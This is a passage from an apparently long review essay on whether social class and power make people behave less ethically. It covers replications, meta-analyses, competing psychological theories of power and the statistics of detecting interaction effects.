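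0.57⁷ ≈ 0.02

He suspected that Piff and colleagues had left out failed studies or run their studies in a way that made false positives more likely.

The p-values also look suspicious. In six of the seven studies, the main result had a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. If effects are real, most p-values should be below 0.01, as Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) point out in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*.

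Piff and colleagues replied that they had run no unreported experiments and had found nothing wrong when they rechecked their procedures. They also objected that the 2% figure depended on debatable assumptions. This objection was reasonable, because a small study's own result gives only a rough idea of how likely the study was to succeed. *It Does Not Follow*, an article in a psychology journal about several of Francis's critiques, accuses him of cherry-picking. A critic who checks enough papers will find some with improbable results by luck alone. Even if Francis was right, the effect could be real but exaggerated, so settling the dispute required new data.

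### Repeating the studies

In *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023), Jung, Smeets and colleagues repeated both driving studies. They preregistered their plans before collecting data, so they could not adjust them to suit the results. They found no evidence that people of higher status drove less ethically. Paul Smeets told the Dutch university news site Folia that the team had worked in Maastricht, Aachen, Rotterdam and Berkeley, and had found no difference in any of them between drivers of cheaper and more expensive cars. Berkeley is in the same area as the original study, so differences between American and European drivers can't explain why the original result did not replicate.

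Pastrick (2020), however, reported on a study of 461 cars in Las Vegas in which drivers of more expensive cars were less likely to give way to pedestrians. Owners of expensive cars may be less considerate in some places, but Jung's replications deserve more weight because the team committed to a method beforehand and tested it in several cities.

Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017), in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, repeated the last of the seven studies four times, with 941 people in all. In one attempt, people of higher class said they were less willing to behave unethically, and in the other three, class made no reliable difference. Listing the benefits of greed made people more willing in three of the four attempts, so the exercise seems to have worked, but it affected people of every class about equally. In the original study,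 listing the benefits changed the relationship between class and unethical behaviour by −0.24 points per rung of the ladder. When Balakrishnan and colleagues pooled that result with their own, the figure was −0.01 (interval −0.07 to 0.05).

Batruch and colleagues repeated the imaginary job negotiation as part of a much larger project, with 33,536 participants in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. Before starting, they revised their plans in response to comments from the original researchers. People of higher class were slightly less likely to lie in the United States, France and India, and there was no reliable difference in Switzerland. The relationship between class and lying was about −0.03 in the United States, on a scale similar to a correlation, compared with about 0.25 in the original study. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists another failed attempt to reproduce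 Piff's findings, from a series of student projects.

Earlier findings that people of higher class score higher on narcissism and entitlement did hold up in the United States, France and India, with relationships between 0.11 and 0.27. People of higher class seem to think more highly of themselves, but they do not seem more willing to lie. Dubois and others had reported that people with more power cheat more for themselves and people with less power cheat more for others. Batruch and colleagues tested whether a similar pattern held for higher and lower class, and found no sign of it in any of the four countries.

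Batruch and colleagues counted the sense of power as one of nine measures of social class, alongside income, education and occupation. The nine measures usually gave results in the same direction, though those based on people's own impressions tended to give larger estimates. A person who feels powerful and a person with a high income may therefore answer some questionnaires similarly, even if neither controls anyone else.

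### The misdelivered envelopes

Most of these studies asked people to predict their own behaviour. In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) observed people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used property values and rents to identify rich and poor households in a Dutch city, then delivered to each an envelope meant for someone else. According to The Billfold's *Are Rich People More Likely to Return a Misdelivered Birthday Card* (2017), each envelope held a card from a grandfather to his grandson, with €5 or €20 either in cash or as a bank-transfer card. The richer households were more than twice as likely to send the envelope back.

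The rich were not necessarily kinder. A poor family may need €20 for groceries, and may be under too much strain to post a stranger's letter. The researchers put cash in some letters and a transfer card in others partly to separate these motives, since cash should tempt a finder more. In an earlier version of the paper, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, they reported that rich and poor households were equally considerate after allowing for the pressures of poverty and the greater value of money to people who have little. Bendahan's experiments are similarly hard to interpret, because leaders with more power also had more to gain.

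### Giving and helping

*Social class and prosociality* (2025), a meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues, pooled 1,106 effects from 471 studies of 2.34 million people in 60 societies. People of higher social class were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065 (interval 0.055 to 0.075). Class accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in prosociality. In a group split evenly between high and low class, a randomly chosen high-class person would be more prosocial than a randomly chosen low-class person about 54% of the time.

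The correlation between higher social class and prosociality was almost the same whether researchers measured class objectively, such as by income, or by people's own sense of their rank (0.066 and 0.063). It was larger for actual behaviour (0.079) than for intentions (0.039), which suggests that richer people help more mainly because they can afford to. The correlation was 0.065 when others could see the behaviour and 0.016 when they could not. Wu suggests in a statement from her institute, *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (2025), that higher classes may care somewhat more about the reputation that visible generosity brings, but only a few studies addressed this. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on power, but their evidence was also limited.

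In large, representative surveys, Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, found that people of higher class were more likely to donate to charity, gave a larger share of their income and volunteered more. Piff and colleagues had earlier cited a national survey in which richer households donated a smaller share of their income. Korndörfer and colleagues point out that such comparisons often leave out households that gave nothing, and poor households are more likely to give nothing. Suppose that one poor household in four gives 4% of its income and the others give nothing, while every rich household gives 2%. The poor give twice the share that the rich do if only donors are counted, but an average of 1% if all households are counted.

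A small average effect can hide effects in opposite directions. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, reanalysed Wu's data on actual behaviour, from 245 studies of 679,721 people. The relationship between class and helping was more positive when helping cost money than when it didn't, and more negative when people helped in person than when they helped at a distance. Richer people may be more likely to donate to a food bank, for example, and poorer people to help a neighbour move furniture.

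Stark and colleagues think this happens because working-class people more often rely on one another for repairs, childcare and other things that richer people pay for, and so come to see themselves as connected to others. They tested this in an experiment with 958 people, varying how much participants had to give and whether they depended on the person they could help. They report that the results support both parts of their explanation. Of the research on class, this experiment bears most directly on power, because having power partly means depending less on others.

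Studies that only compare rich and poor people can't show the effects of power, because both groups usually had the same power over the person they affected. Every participant in the job negotiation played the employer, and every household that received an envelope could decide whether the grandson got his money. The results suggest that wealth doesn't make people abuse such power more, but they don't show how people would behave with more power. Researchers could learn more by comparing how landlords treat tenants who have nowhere else to go and tenants who could easily move.

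## Why would power change how people treat others?

Suppose a tenant who can't afford to move tells her landlord that the boiler has broken and her baby has a cough, and he does nothing for a week. He may not have taken in the part about the baby. He may have understood but felt nothing, or felt sorry for them but spent the money on a holiday. Psychologists have proposed theories of power that roughly match these three possibilities. Most start from the fact that the tenant needs the landlord more than he needs her. They disagree about how this affects him, and one theory implies that it would make him fix the boiler sooner.

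### Paying less attention

In *Controlling other people* (1993), the psychologist Susan Fiske argued that people pay attention to those who control what happens to them, because they need to predict what those people will do. A tenant, for example, has more reason to notice her landlord's moods than he has to notice hers. Fiske argued that powerful people don't need to pay attention to others to get what they want, and often can't because they have too much else to attend to. Those with a strong need to dominate may not want to pay attention. People who pay little attention to individuals rely more on stereotypes and treat others accordingly. Stereotypes also help to justify existing inequalities, so Fiske thought that power and stereotyping reinforce each other.

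Researchers can test these reasons for inattention separately. A landlord with only one tenant isn't overloaded, so if he ignores her, it must be for another reason. If he loses money when she moves out, he has a reason to learn what she wants. It would count against Fiske's account if powerful people remained inattentive even when their own success depended on the people below them.

There is evidence against the simplest version of Fiske's theory. In a meta-analysis, Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu found that people with more power were no worse overall at reading others, and remembered more about them. Fiske could still be right about people whose power is secure. People who had reason to fear losing their power recognised anger quickly, as one would expect if people pay attention when they need to.

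### Acting more freely

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's approach-inhibition theory, published in 2003, concerns action as well as attention. It builds on the psychologist Jeffrey Gray's idea that two systems in the brain regulate behaviour. The approach system makes people notice rewards and go after them, while the inhibition system makes them stop, look for threats and think carefully. According to the theory, the approach system dominates in powerful people because they have more rewards within reach and fewer people who can stop them. They feel good, judge quickly and act on their impulses, including impulses that hurt others. People without power face more threats, so they are more careful and pay more attention to other people.

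According to Psych Safety, the theory contains 12 propositions and 29 hypotheses. Its supporting evidence includes findings that powerful people eat more messily and take second helpings more readily. Another finding is that United States Supreme Court justices who wrote for a minority reasoned in more complex ways than those who wrote for a unanimous court. But that difference may have little to do with power, because a dissenting justice has to answer the majority's arguments, while the author of a unanimous opinion has no opponents on the bench.

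The theory's main predictions did well in the 2025 meta-analysis by Sabey and colleagues, but some of its steps are uncertain. In *How Power Affects People*, Guinote (2017) reports mixed evidence that power improves people's mood. She also questions whether power makes people seek rewards, citing a study of monkeys housed first alone and then in groups. The monkeys that became dominant had more dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, but the subordinate monkeys gave themselves more cocaine when they could. If high rank simply increased the appetite for rewards, the dominant monkeys should have taken more. But the subordinates may have wanted the drug to relieve stress.

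It is also unclear whether power makes thinking more automatic. The review *Power and Cognitive Functioning* points out that people can use mental shortcuts deliberately, so a powerful person who uses one isn't necessarily acting on impulse.

*Power leads to action because it releases the psychological brakes on action* (2020) reviews two decades of research and concludes that power removes restraint more than it adds drive. Powerful people see failure as less likely and less painful, and they notice less of what others think and feel, so they see less reason to hold back. If power only removed restraint, a landlord who bought a second house would want money as much as before but worry less about his tenants' reactions. Bendahan and colleagues made this assumption in their equation.

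Approach-inhibition theory implies that powerful people should be quicker both to help others and to take things for themselves. The theory would be wrong if power increased only selfish acts, or if people with power were no bolder than people in a neutral group. Wei and Jiao's similar figures for speaking up and for misconduct fit the theory. But because it predicts more action of every kind, it doesn't predict whether a particular landlord will spend his money on a holiday or on a boiler for his tenants.

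### Feeling further away

Magee and Smith (2013), in *The social distance theory of power*, argue that when two people depend on each other unequally, the one who needs the other less feels less close. For example, a landlord who needs his tenant less than she needs him is less open to her influence, thinks less about what she is thinking and responds less to her emotions. Distance also makes people think more abstractly, so he may think of "the flats on Mill Road" while she thinks of the draught beside the cot.

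Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues reported five experiments on this idea in *Power Increases Social Distance* (2012). They noted that researchers had often used distance to explain the effects of power but had little direct evidence for it. Some of the best indirect evidence comes from Van Kleef's study of conversations about painful events, in which powerful listeners noticed the talkers' distress about as well as others did but were less moved by it. This fits Magee and Smith's theory better than Fiske's.

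A more direct test would be to make powerful people pay attention, for instance by asking the landlord to read a detailed letter about the cold flat and then answer questions about it. If he had only been inattentive, he should become as concerned as anyone else. If he felt distant, he could answer every question correctly and still not care. Magee and Smith's theory would fail if powerful people felt as close to the weaker person as the weaker person felt to them, yet still responded less.

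The theory compares the stronger person only with the weaker one, and not with someone in a neutral position. A landlord, for example, may feel no more distant from his tenant than from any stranger, while the tenant feels closer to him because she needs him.

In a special issue on power, Bettache and colleagues describe experiments by Wildschut and Insko that separated two parts of power. In some games, players controlled the other side's outcomes, and in others they controlled their own. Both kinds of control made people more competitive, mainly out of greed rather than fear. Fiske's account explains why people who control their own outcomes would be less considerate, since they no longer need anyone. It explains less well why control over someone else's outcomes would have a similar effect. Magee and Smith's theory can explain both, because either kind of control makes one side depend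 more on the other. A simpler explanation, which involves no change in feeling, is that powerful players could be greedy at less risk to themselves.

### Concentrating on a goal

Guinote argues that power makes people pursue their current goal more single-mindedly. Powerful people face fewer constraints, so they can concentrate on that goal and ignore the rest. They decide faster, start sooner and keep going longer. They pay attention to other people if those people matter to the goal. A landlord who is busy buying another building may forget a tenant's broken boiler, but if he is trying to sell the tenant's building as a well-run investment, he may have the boiler fixed the same day.

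Guinote thinks these goals come more often from a person's job or inclinations than from a desire for pleasure. She cites experiments in which people with power were quicker to move an annoying fan, made the first offer in negotiations more often and solved a higher proportion of anagrams. People may also choose leaders who are already single-minded. In a survey she cites, three quarters of British Members of Parliament named decisiveness as the most important quality in a prime minister, while 32% considered honesty important.

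*Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment that shows how such concentration might work. In it, 52 students filled in incomplete words. For one group, some of these could only form words related to power, such as "boss" and "authority". The students then invented names for kinds of pasta, nuclear elements and painkillers. They saw examples with typical endings, such as "plutonium" and "radon", and were told not to copy any part of them. On average, 40% of the power group's names avoided the typical endings, compared with 18% in the neutral group.

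Galinsky and colleagues concluded that power makes people less susceptible to their surroundings. Other experiments, including some of Guinote's, had found powerful people more responsive to their surroundings than less powerful people. Galinsky and colleagues argue that the findings are compatible if powerful people respond to whatever helps them reach a goal and ignore everything else. In their experiment, the goal was originality, and the examples hindered it. The experiment usefully included a neutral group, but the experiment was small and relied on a subtle prime, a kind whose effects independent teams have generally failed to replicate.

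Power can also give people the goal they pursue. In three experiments by Fast and a co-author, people identified more with a role when it gave them power, and behaved more in keeping with it. Power might therefore make a nurse and a debt collector less alike, because each would do more of what the job requires. *Ranking low, feeling high*, a study of workplaces, proposes that low-ranking employees who feel powerful are especially likely to respond to fair treatment by helping.

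The weakness of Guinote's account is that it can explain almost any result afterwards. Whether or not the landlord fixes the boiler, a supporter of the theory could name a goal that explains his choice. A fair test has to set the goal beforehand. For example, researchers could ask managers and people without power to find out how well a new employee is coping. If the managers paid no closer attention than the others, despite trying to succeed, that would count against the theory.

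### Feeling responsible

The tenant's dependence might also move the landlord to act, because he knows that nobody else will repair the boiler if he doesn't. Tost argues in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?* (2015) that psychologists have overlooked this effect partly because of how they study power.

Tost distinguishes a person's conscious belief that he has power from mental associations with power, such as being strong, bold and in control. A word puzzle can trigger these associations in someone who has no power. In her model, both the associations and the belief make people more assertive, but the belief also makes them feel responsible, which makes them respond more to others' needs. An experiment that triggers only the associations would therefore show powerful people's assertiveness but miss their sense of responsibility.

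Tost adds that people in high positions often have reason to feel less powerful than they look. A university dean may have formal authority to impose a new programme, but it will fail if professors refuse to cooperate. Managing more people can make a supervisor feel either more powerful or overwhelmed by their demands. Even if high rank triggers selfish associations automatically, people can stop and consider what their organisation expects of them.

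Tost and Johnson (2019), in *The prosocial side of power*, propose that powerful people feel responsible because they know their subordinates depend on them, and because teams and organisations have norms about using power for others' benefit. In their account, this sense of responsibility leads to solidarity with the subordinates. Fiske draws the opposite conclusion from the same unequal relationship. A landlord may think mainly about how little he needs his tenant, as Fiske expects, or about how much she needs him, as Tost and Johnson expect.

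*When the boss steps up* (Williams, Lopiano and Heller) reports two workplace field studies in which employees with more structural power felt more responsible for unpleasant tasks. The studies were correlational, so the link may arise because responsible people get promoted more often. And a manager who takes on a tedious report may be thinking of the deadline rather than of the colleague who would otherwise have to write it.

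Gobel, Choi and Uchida (2025), in *Entrusted power enhances psychological other-orientation and altruistic behavioural tendencies*, examined where people think their power comes from. Some see it as earned by merit, and others as entrusted to them by other people. In three studies with 926 participants, those who saw their power as entrusted took others' perspectives more, felt more of what others felt and were more inclined to act altruistically. Bettache and colleagues report that the difference appeared in both Japan and the United States, where the work included surveys and experiments.

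In the surveys, considerate people may have been more likely to describe their power as entrusted to them. The experiments help to rule this out, but the reported comparison is between two groups of powerholders. It shows that entrusted power is better for others than achieved power, but not whether either makes people kinder or colder than having no power would. Bettache and colleagues take the results to show that achieved power reduces concern for others, a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

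People may also have selfish reasons for talking about responsibility. *Power shapes power construal* (2024) points out that leaders often have to meet their group's needs, or at least express concern about them, to stay in power. A better test of responsibility is whether powerful people privately make sacrifices to help someone who can do nothing in return.

Bendahan's games came close to this test, and most leaders with high power failed it, so knowing that others depend on them isn't enough to make people generous. Tost and Johnson can reply that their theory applies particularly to teams with shared work and norms of benevolence, which the anonymous players lacked. That is reasonable, but it implies that the norms account for much of the responsibility leaders feel. Their theory would be wrong if leaders of real teams, where such norms are strong, felt no more responsible than people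 without power.

### Keeping the strong in check

In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm examines why people restrain themselves. He points out that the African apes live in hierarchies, as do people in kingdoms and states, but nomadic hunter-gatherers generally don't let any man rule over the others. Boehm thought hunter-gatherers probably still had the desire to dominate. He argued that would-be subordinates form a coalition to hold down anyone who tries to take charge. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weak jointly dominate the strong.

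The coalition usually has milder methods than violence. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists criticism, ridicule, disobedience and desertion, as well as removal and assassination. Groups may also shun or expel a bully, and some kill him if that fails. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) cites reports that the !Kung of southern Africa executed extremely aggressive men and that Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land, Australia, eliminated men who tried to dominate them. Another Australian group handed over a quarrelsome man, reputed to have strong magic, to its neighbours' vengeance party. In South America, the Yaruro killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders.

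Boehm thought that humans lived this way for thousands of generations, until hierarchies began to spread within the past 12,000 years. A group has to agree on what counts as bullying before it can punish a bully, so he suggested that morality and political equality may have emerged together. People who shared food and kept their tempers did well in such groups, while those who pushed others around risked ridicule, exile or death. If so, human restraint developed among people who could be punished by others. Someone who becomes too powerful for the group to punish still wants to dominate but has lost one of the main reasons to control that desire. In the landlord's case, it would matter whether his tenants could jointly withhold the rent.

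Other anthropologists had explained equality without assuming that anyone intended it. Nomads can't carry much property, for example, and people who can easily leave a camp are hard to rule. Boehm replied that each explanation applies only to some egalitarian societies, since settled farmers and cattle herders can be egalitarian too. In his view, such societies all have small local groups and a conviction that nobody should be bossy. This is a good argument against any single environmental cause, but different causes could still have produced equality in different places.

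It is much harder to show that this history changed human nature. Boehm proposed that by suppressing bullies and cheats, groups allowed genes for altruism to spread, but he acknowledged that he had no decisive evidence and was more confident about the politics than the genetics. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* discusses the related idea that humans in effect domesticated themselves through selection against hot-tempered aggression. It assumes that our ancestors lived under alpha males who had won their position by fighting, which nobody can observe directly.

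Critics also question whether prehistoric societies were as equal as Boehm believed. The main evidence for his view comes from recent foragers, who may differ from ancient ones. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* cites archaeological signs of inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific Northwest coast of North America. Boehm's claim was about nomadic bands, so the strongest evidence against it would be signs that such bands commonly had rulers before farming.

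Equality has limits even in egalitarian groups. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* notes that women's position in hunter-gatherer societies ranges from near equality to severe subordination. Boehm himself acknowledged that the equality often applied more to men. Men can band together to stop any one of them from ruling the others while all of them rule their wives. Even among the Hadza of Tanzania, a well-known egalitarian people, men with better reputations as hunters had younger wives, according to *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*. Altschul (2024), in *Whither dominance?*, cites a study of 60 societies in which people often treated deference to superiors as a virtue and never as a vice, so people can resent bossy men and still respect leaders who seem to deserve it.

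A group can also keep bullies in check without its members caring about each other. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) describes a simulated population of entirely selfish individuals who wanted to dominate others and resented being dominated. As their capacity for language grew, they could gossip about whoever was on top and form coalitions against him, until the population abruptly became egalitarian. The simulation shows that this is possible, not that it happened in prehistory. Boehm's evidence that foragers punish domineering men is therefore stronger than his explanation of altruism. His argument would not explain people's restraint if they were equally restrained towards those who could never retaliate.

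### What the theories predict

The table compares the theories' predictions with the evidence from replications, meta-analyses and games played for real money. Several of the theorists wrote little about cheating, so some entries in the cheating column are inferences from their arguments. Few experiments have tested the theories against one another, and a result that fits one theory often fits others.

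| Theory | Effect of power on empathy | Effect on cheating and exploitation | Effect on helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less attention (Fiske) | Less accurate reading of others: fared poorly | No clear prediction | Less, because need goes unnoticed: fared poorly |
| Approach-inhibition (Keltner and others) | Less attention to others: mixed results | More, when it pays: supported where leaders control money, weak for a mere sense of power | More, when people already want to help: mixed results |
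| Social distance (Magee and Smith) | Less concern for people in distress: fared fairly well, mostly on self-reports | More, when victims seem remote: little tested | Less: no general decline in experiments |
| Goal pursuit (Guinote) | Depends on the goal: fared fairly well, but hard to disprove | Depends on the goal: little tested | Depends on the goal: little tested |
| Responsibility (Tost and Johnson) | More, especially when power seems entrusted: promising early results | Less: fared poorly in anonymous games, little tested in real teams | More, in cooperative groups: some support |
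| Reverse dominance (Boehm) | No clear prediction | More, when the weak cannot punish: fits the money games, which did not vary punishment | More, when others can see: weak support |

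## Does power corrupt people or amplify what they already are?

Three claims could explain why Lord Acton's great men were bad. The corruption claim is that power makes nearly everyone behave worse. The amplification claim is that power lets people act on traits they already have, so selfish people behave worse while considerate people stay as they were or improve. The selection claim is that power changes nobody, but worse people are more likely to get it.

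All three claims have some support. In Bendahan's games, leaders who gained more control over real money became more selfish even if they had scored high on honesty, as the corruption claim predicts. Several other studies report that feeling powerful makes some people behave better and others worse, but this evidence is less reliable. Dishonest students were more interested than honest ones in government jobs in India but less interested in Denmark, so whether these jobs attract dishonest people seems to depend on what the jobs offer.

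### Why averages cannot settle the question

Suppose that, without power, half of people abuse others' trust 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, for an average of 30%. An investigator then finds that people in power abuse trust 45% of the time. Any of the three claims could explain that figure.

| | Abuse by the more honest half | Abuse by the less honest half | Powerholders from the less honest half | Average abuse |
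|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without power | 10% | 50% | – | 30% |
| Corruption | 25% | 65% | One half | 45% |
| Amplification | 5% | 85% | One half | 45% |
| Selection | 10% | 50% | Seven-eighths | 45% |

In the last row, nobody's conduct has changed, and the average is

(1/8 × 10%) + (7/8 × 50%) = 45%

The three cases call for different remedies. If the selection claim is right, choosing powerholders by lottery would bring abuse back down to 30%, but it would not reduce abuse in the other two cases. If power amplifies what people already are, appointing only people from the more honest half would cut abuse to 5%, but if power corrupts, those people would still abuse trust 25% of the time.

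Random assignment rules out selection, but researchers also need to know what participants were like beforehand to tell corruption from amplification. In the corruption row, power raises abuse by 15 percentage points in both halves. In the amplification row, it lowers abuse by 5 points in one half and raises it by 35 in the other. Statisticians call this 40-point difference in power's effect an interaction.

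Corruption and amplification can also happen together. If the rates rose from 10% to 15% and from 50% to 75%, the average would again be 45%. Both halves would behave worse, and the gap between them would grow from 40 points to 60. But both rates would have risen by half, so in proportional terms power would have affected both halves equally. The clearest sign of amplification is therefore that power makes some people behave better and others worse.

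Evidence that power increases both good and bad behaviour isn't enough to show that it amplifies what people already are. Sabey, whose meta-analysis linked power to both helping and aggression, told the W. P. Carey School of Business that power is "like caffeine" because it strengthens what would normally be there. But power may make the same people both more helpful and more aggressive, which would make them more active without widening the differences between them.

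### Considerate and selfish people

In *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) ran an early test of whether power amplifies what people already are. They compared people with a communal orientation, who help because others need it, with people with an exchange orientation, who expect something comparable in return. They predicted that power would remind communal people of their responsibilities and exchange-oriented people of their own interests. They brought power to mind with words in the first study and with features of the participants' surroundings in two others. In all three, communal people responded in more socially responsible ways and exchange-oriented people in more self-interested ones.

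Amplification predicts this reversal. However, the cues were subtle primes, and independent teams have generally failed to reproduce the effects of such primes. Being reminded of power also doesn't give people any control over others, so the result needs to be confirmed in people who hold real power.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues studied moral identity, or how central being moral is to a person's self-image, in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). In a survey of working adults and in a laboratory experiment, people with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly when they felt powerful, and people with a weak one acted more selfishly. The researchers attributed this to moral awareness, or noticing that a decision has a moral side. On their account, feeling powerful makes a manager with a strong moral identity more likely to see charging a family dinner to the company as a moral question,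 and makes a manager with a weak one less likely to.

People who describe themselves as moral may also exaggerate how well they behave. That would make them look better at every level of power, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the gap widens when people feel powerful. A more serious problem is that honesty did not seem to protect Bendahan's leaders, who controlled other people's pay, from corruption. Honesty isn't the same trait as moral identity, so the two findings may be compatible. It is also possible that people of good character behave well when they merely feel powerful, but not when there is money to take.

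Amplification might also explain why power has no consistent effect on how accurately people read others. *Social Power Facilitates the Effect of Prosocial Orientation on Empathic Accuracy* (Côté, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) reports three studies in which prosocial people, who are inclined to care about others' welfare, were better at reading emotions, especially if they had more power. In the second study, the researchers induced both a prosocial orientation and a feeling of power or powerlessness. The prosocial orientation improved participants' judgement of a stranger's emotions only if they felt powerful. In the third study, which used a standard test of empathic accuracy, the link was stronger among employees in powerful positions, so the pattern isn't limited to people who have just been thinking about power.

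The first study is harder to interpret. Côté and colleagues used the variation of heart rate with breathing as a sign of a prosocial orientation. Van Kleef and colleagues had suggested that the same variation was a sign of powerful listeners shielding themselves from a talker's distress. Christopher Oveis worked on both studies. If the signal can indicate either concern for others or self-protection, it is weak evidence of either. The other two studies measured accuracy, which is different from kindness, so they do not show that power made caring people treat anyone better.

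### Planting the thought first

Lamprinakos, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Power can increase but also decrease cheating depending on what thoughts are validated*, tested amplification without relying on differences between people. They argued that power makes people feel confident, and that people mistake this for confidence in whatever they are thinking. Power should then make people more likely to cheat if they have just been thinking of cheating as exciting, and less likely if they have been thinking of it as shameful.

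In the first experiment, 308 university students in Greece wrote down three positive or three negative thoughts that people might have if they cheated. They then did the recall prime and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to be unfaithful to their partner. In the second experiment, 345 online workers did the same two writing exercises and then tried to solve 20 number puzzles for $0.20 each. A fake error message said the computer had lost their answers and asked them to enter their own scores. They also reported their own scores on five scrambled words, which earned lottery tickets. The computer had kept the true scores, so the researchers knew how much each person had exaggerated.

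| Average | Recalled power: positive thoughts | Recalled power: negative thoughts | Recalled lacking power: positive thoughts | Recalled lacking power: negative thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of infidelity (1 to 9) | 4.81 | 2.54 | 3.93 | 3.28 |
| Puzzles falsely claimed | 7.04 | 2.64 | 5.76 | 4.39 |
| Words falsely claimed | 1.28 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.75 |

The thoughts had a larger effect on every measure among people who had recalled having power. In that group, those who had written positive thoughts claimed 4.40 more unsolved puzzles than those who had written negative ones, compared with a gap of 1.37 among people who had recalled lacking power. The interactions were statistically significant for infidelity (p = 0.003), puzzles (p = 0.02) and words (p = 0.02).

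Averaged over both kinds of thought, power had no reliable effect on any of the three measures. The earlier evidence that recalling power makes people cheat for money came from about 30 students rolling dice. The new experiment was more than ten times as large, and it showed no sign of a general tendency for people who feel powerful to cheat more. It wasn't a replication, though, since everyone had first written about cheating.

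Lamprinakos and colleagues report that power increased cheating when people's thoughts were positive and reduced it when they were negative, but each half of that claim held in only some of their tests. When they combined the puzzles and the words, recalling power reliably reduced cheating among people with negative thoughts (p = 0.03) but didn't reliably increase it among people with positive thoughts (p = 0.13). For infidelity, the increase was clear (p = 0.008) and the decrease was uncertain (p = 0.08). The tests with real money therefore give better evidence that power makes people more honest than that it makes them less honest.

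Neither experiment had a neutral group, so powerlessness may have made people distrust their own thoughts while power had no effect. The first experiment was also meant for students in relationships, but a third of the participants said at the end that they were single and another fifth didn't answer. The interaction was still significant among the 143 who said they had a partner.

These experiments are weaker evidence about character, because a thought prompted by an experimenter is different from a value someone has held for 20 years. Lamprinakos and colleagues suggest that power could strengthen long-held tendencies in the same way, but they did not test this. They also expect the effect only when the thinking comes before the power. If power comes first, they expect it to make people think less. A new manager brings her old values to the job but meets most of its temptations after her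 promotion, so it isn't obvious which prediction applies to her.

### Why interactions need large samples

An experiment that asks whether power changes behaviour compares two averages. An experiment that asks whether power affects selfish people more than considerate people compares four, because it has to estimate the effect of power in each group and then subtract one effect from the other. Each average comes from only a quarter of the participants, and the uncertainties in all four add up. With N participants divided equally, and behaviour measured in standard deviations, the standard errors are

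two averages: √(2/N + 2/N) = 2/√N

four averages: √(4/N + 4/N + 4/N + 4/N) = 4/√N

To test whether power amplifies what people already are, researchers must check whether its effect differs between selfish and considerate people. In a sample of the same size, the standard error of that difference, called an interaction, is twice that of power's average effect. Since the standard error falls only with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. For an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of d = 0.4, researchers need about 200 people. To show that power has that effect on selfish people and none on considerate people, they need about 780. If it has half the effect on considerate people, they need about 3,100.

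The detection limits that Lamprinakos and colleagues report, converted to standard deviations, imply that their samples had an 80% chance of detecting the interaction only if the effects of power on the two groups differed by at least 0.6. In the puzzle and word tasks the difference was only about 0.5, so the experiment had a substantial chance of missing the interaction even if it was real.

Researchers can also choose among many traits that might change the effect of power. Suppose a team measures ten unrelated traits, none of which matters. The probability that at least one will produce a significant interaction by chance is

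1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If a study tests ten traits and reports only the one that changed the effect of power, readers can't tell that the other nine were tested. This concern applies equally to communal orientation, moral identity and testosterone, which seemed to strengthen the effect of power in Bendahan's study. It is somewhat reassuring that several traits give a similar pattern, but stronger evidence would come from independent teams repeating one of these studies with a thousand people and a plan published beforehand.

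### Culture

Some cultures may teach people to associate power with duties, and others with opportunities. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) compared individualists, who think of themselves mainly as separate people with their own goals, with collectivists, who think of themselves mainly as members of a family or other group. They ran four studies with 447 people in all, one of which compared samples from Britain and China, and measured willingness to act corruptly, abuse of discretion and bribe-taking. Individualists with power were more corrupt than those without it, while collectivists with power were less corrupt than those without it.

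The four studies had 447 participants in total, an average of about 112 each. A study of that size, with people divided equally by power and by culture, has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the effect of power differs between the two cultures by more than one standard deviation. Few effects in psychology are that large. Cai and colleagues also pooled their results in a meta-analysis, which makes the estimate more precise but cannot show whether another team would find the same thing.

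Britain and China differ in many ways besides collectivism, including how severely the state punishes bribery, so the comparison of countries is the weakest part of the evidence. The studies of individual orientation avoid this problem, but their results are hard to reconcile with Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis, which found that the sense of power was more strongly related to goal-seeking behaviour in countries where people accept inequality more readily, such as China. The findings don't directly contradict each other, because the meta-analysis counted speaking up as well as misconduct as goal-seeking, and accepting inequality isn't the same as being collectivist. Still, given both findings, it is unsafe to assume that power is less dangerous in collectivist countries.

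### Who wants a government job?

Selection is difficult to study because nobody can measure how honest ministers were before they took office. Economists have instead tested students who are about to choose a career. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Hanna and Wang asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results, and paid them half a rupee for each point they reported. An honest player scores 147 points on average and has about a 1% chance of scoring 173 or more, yet 34% of the students reported scores that high.

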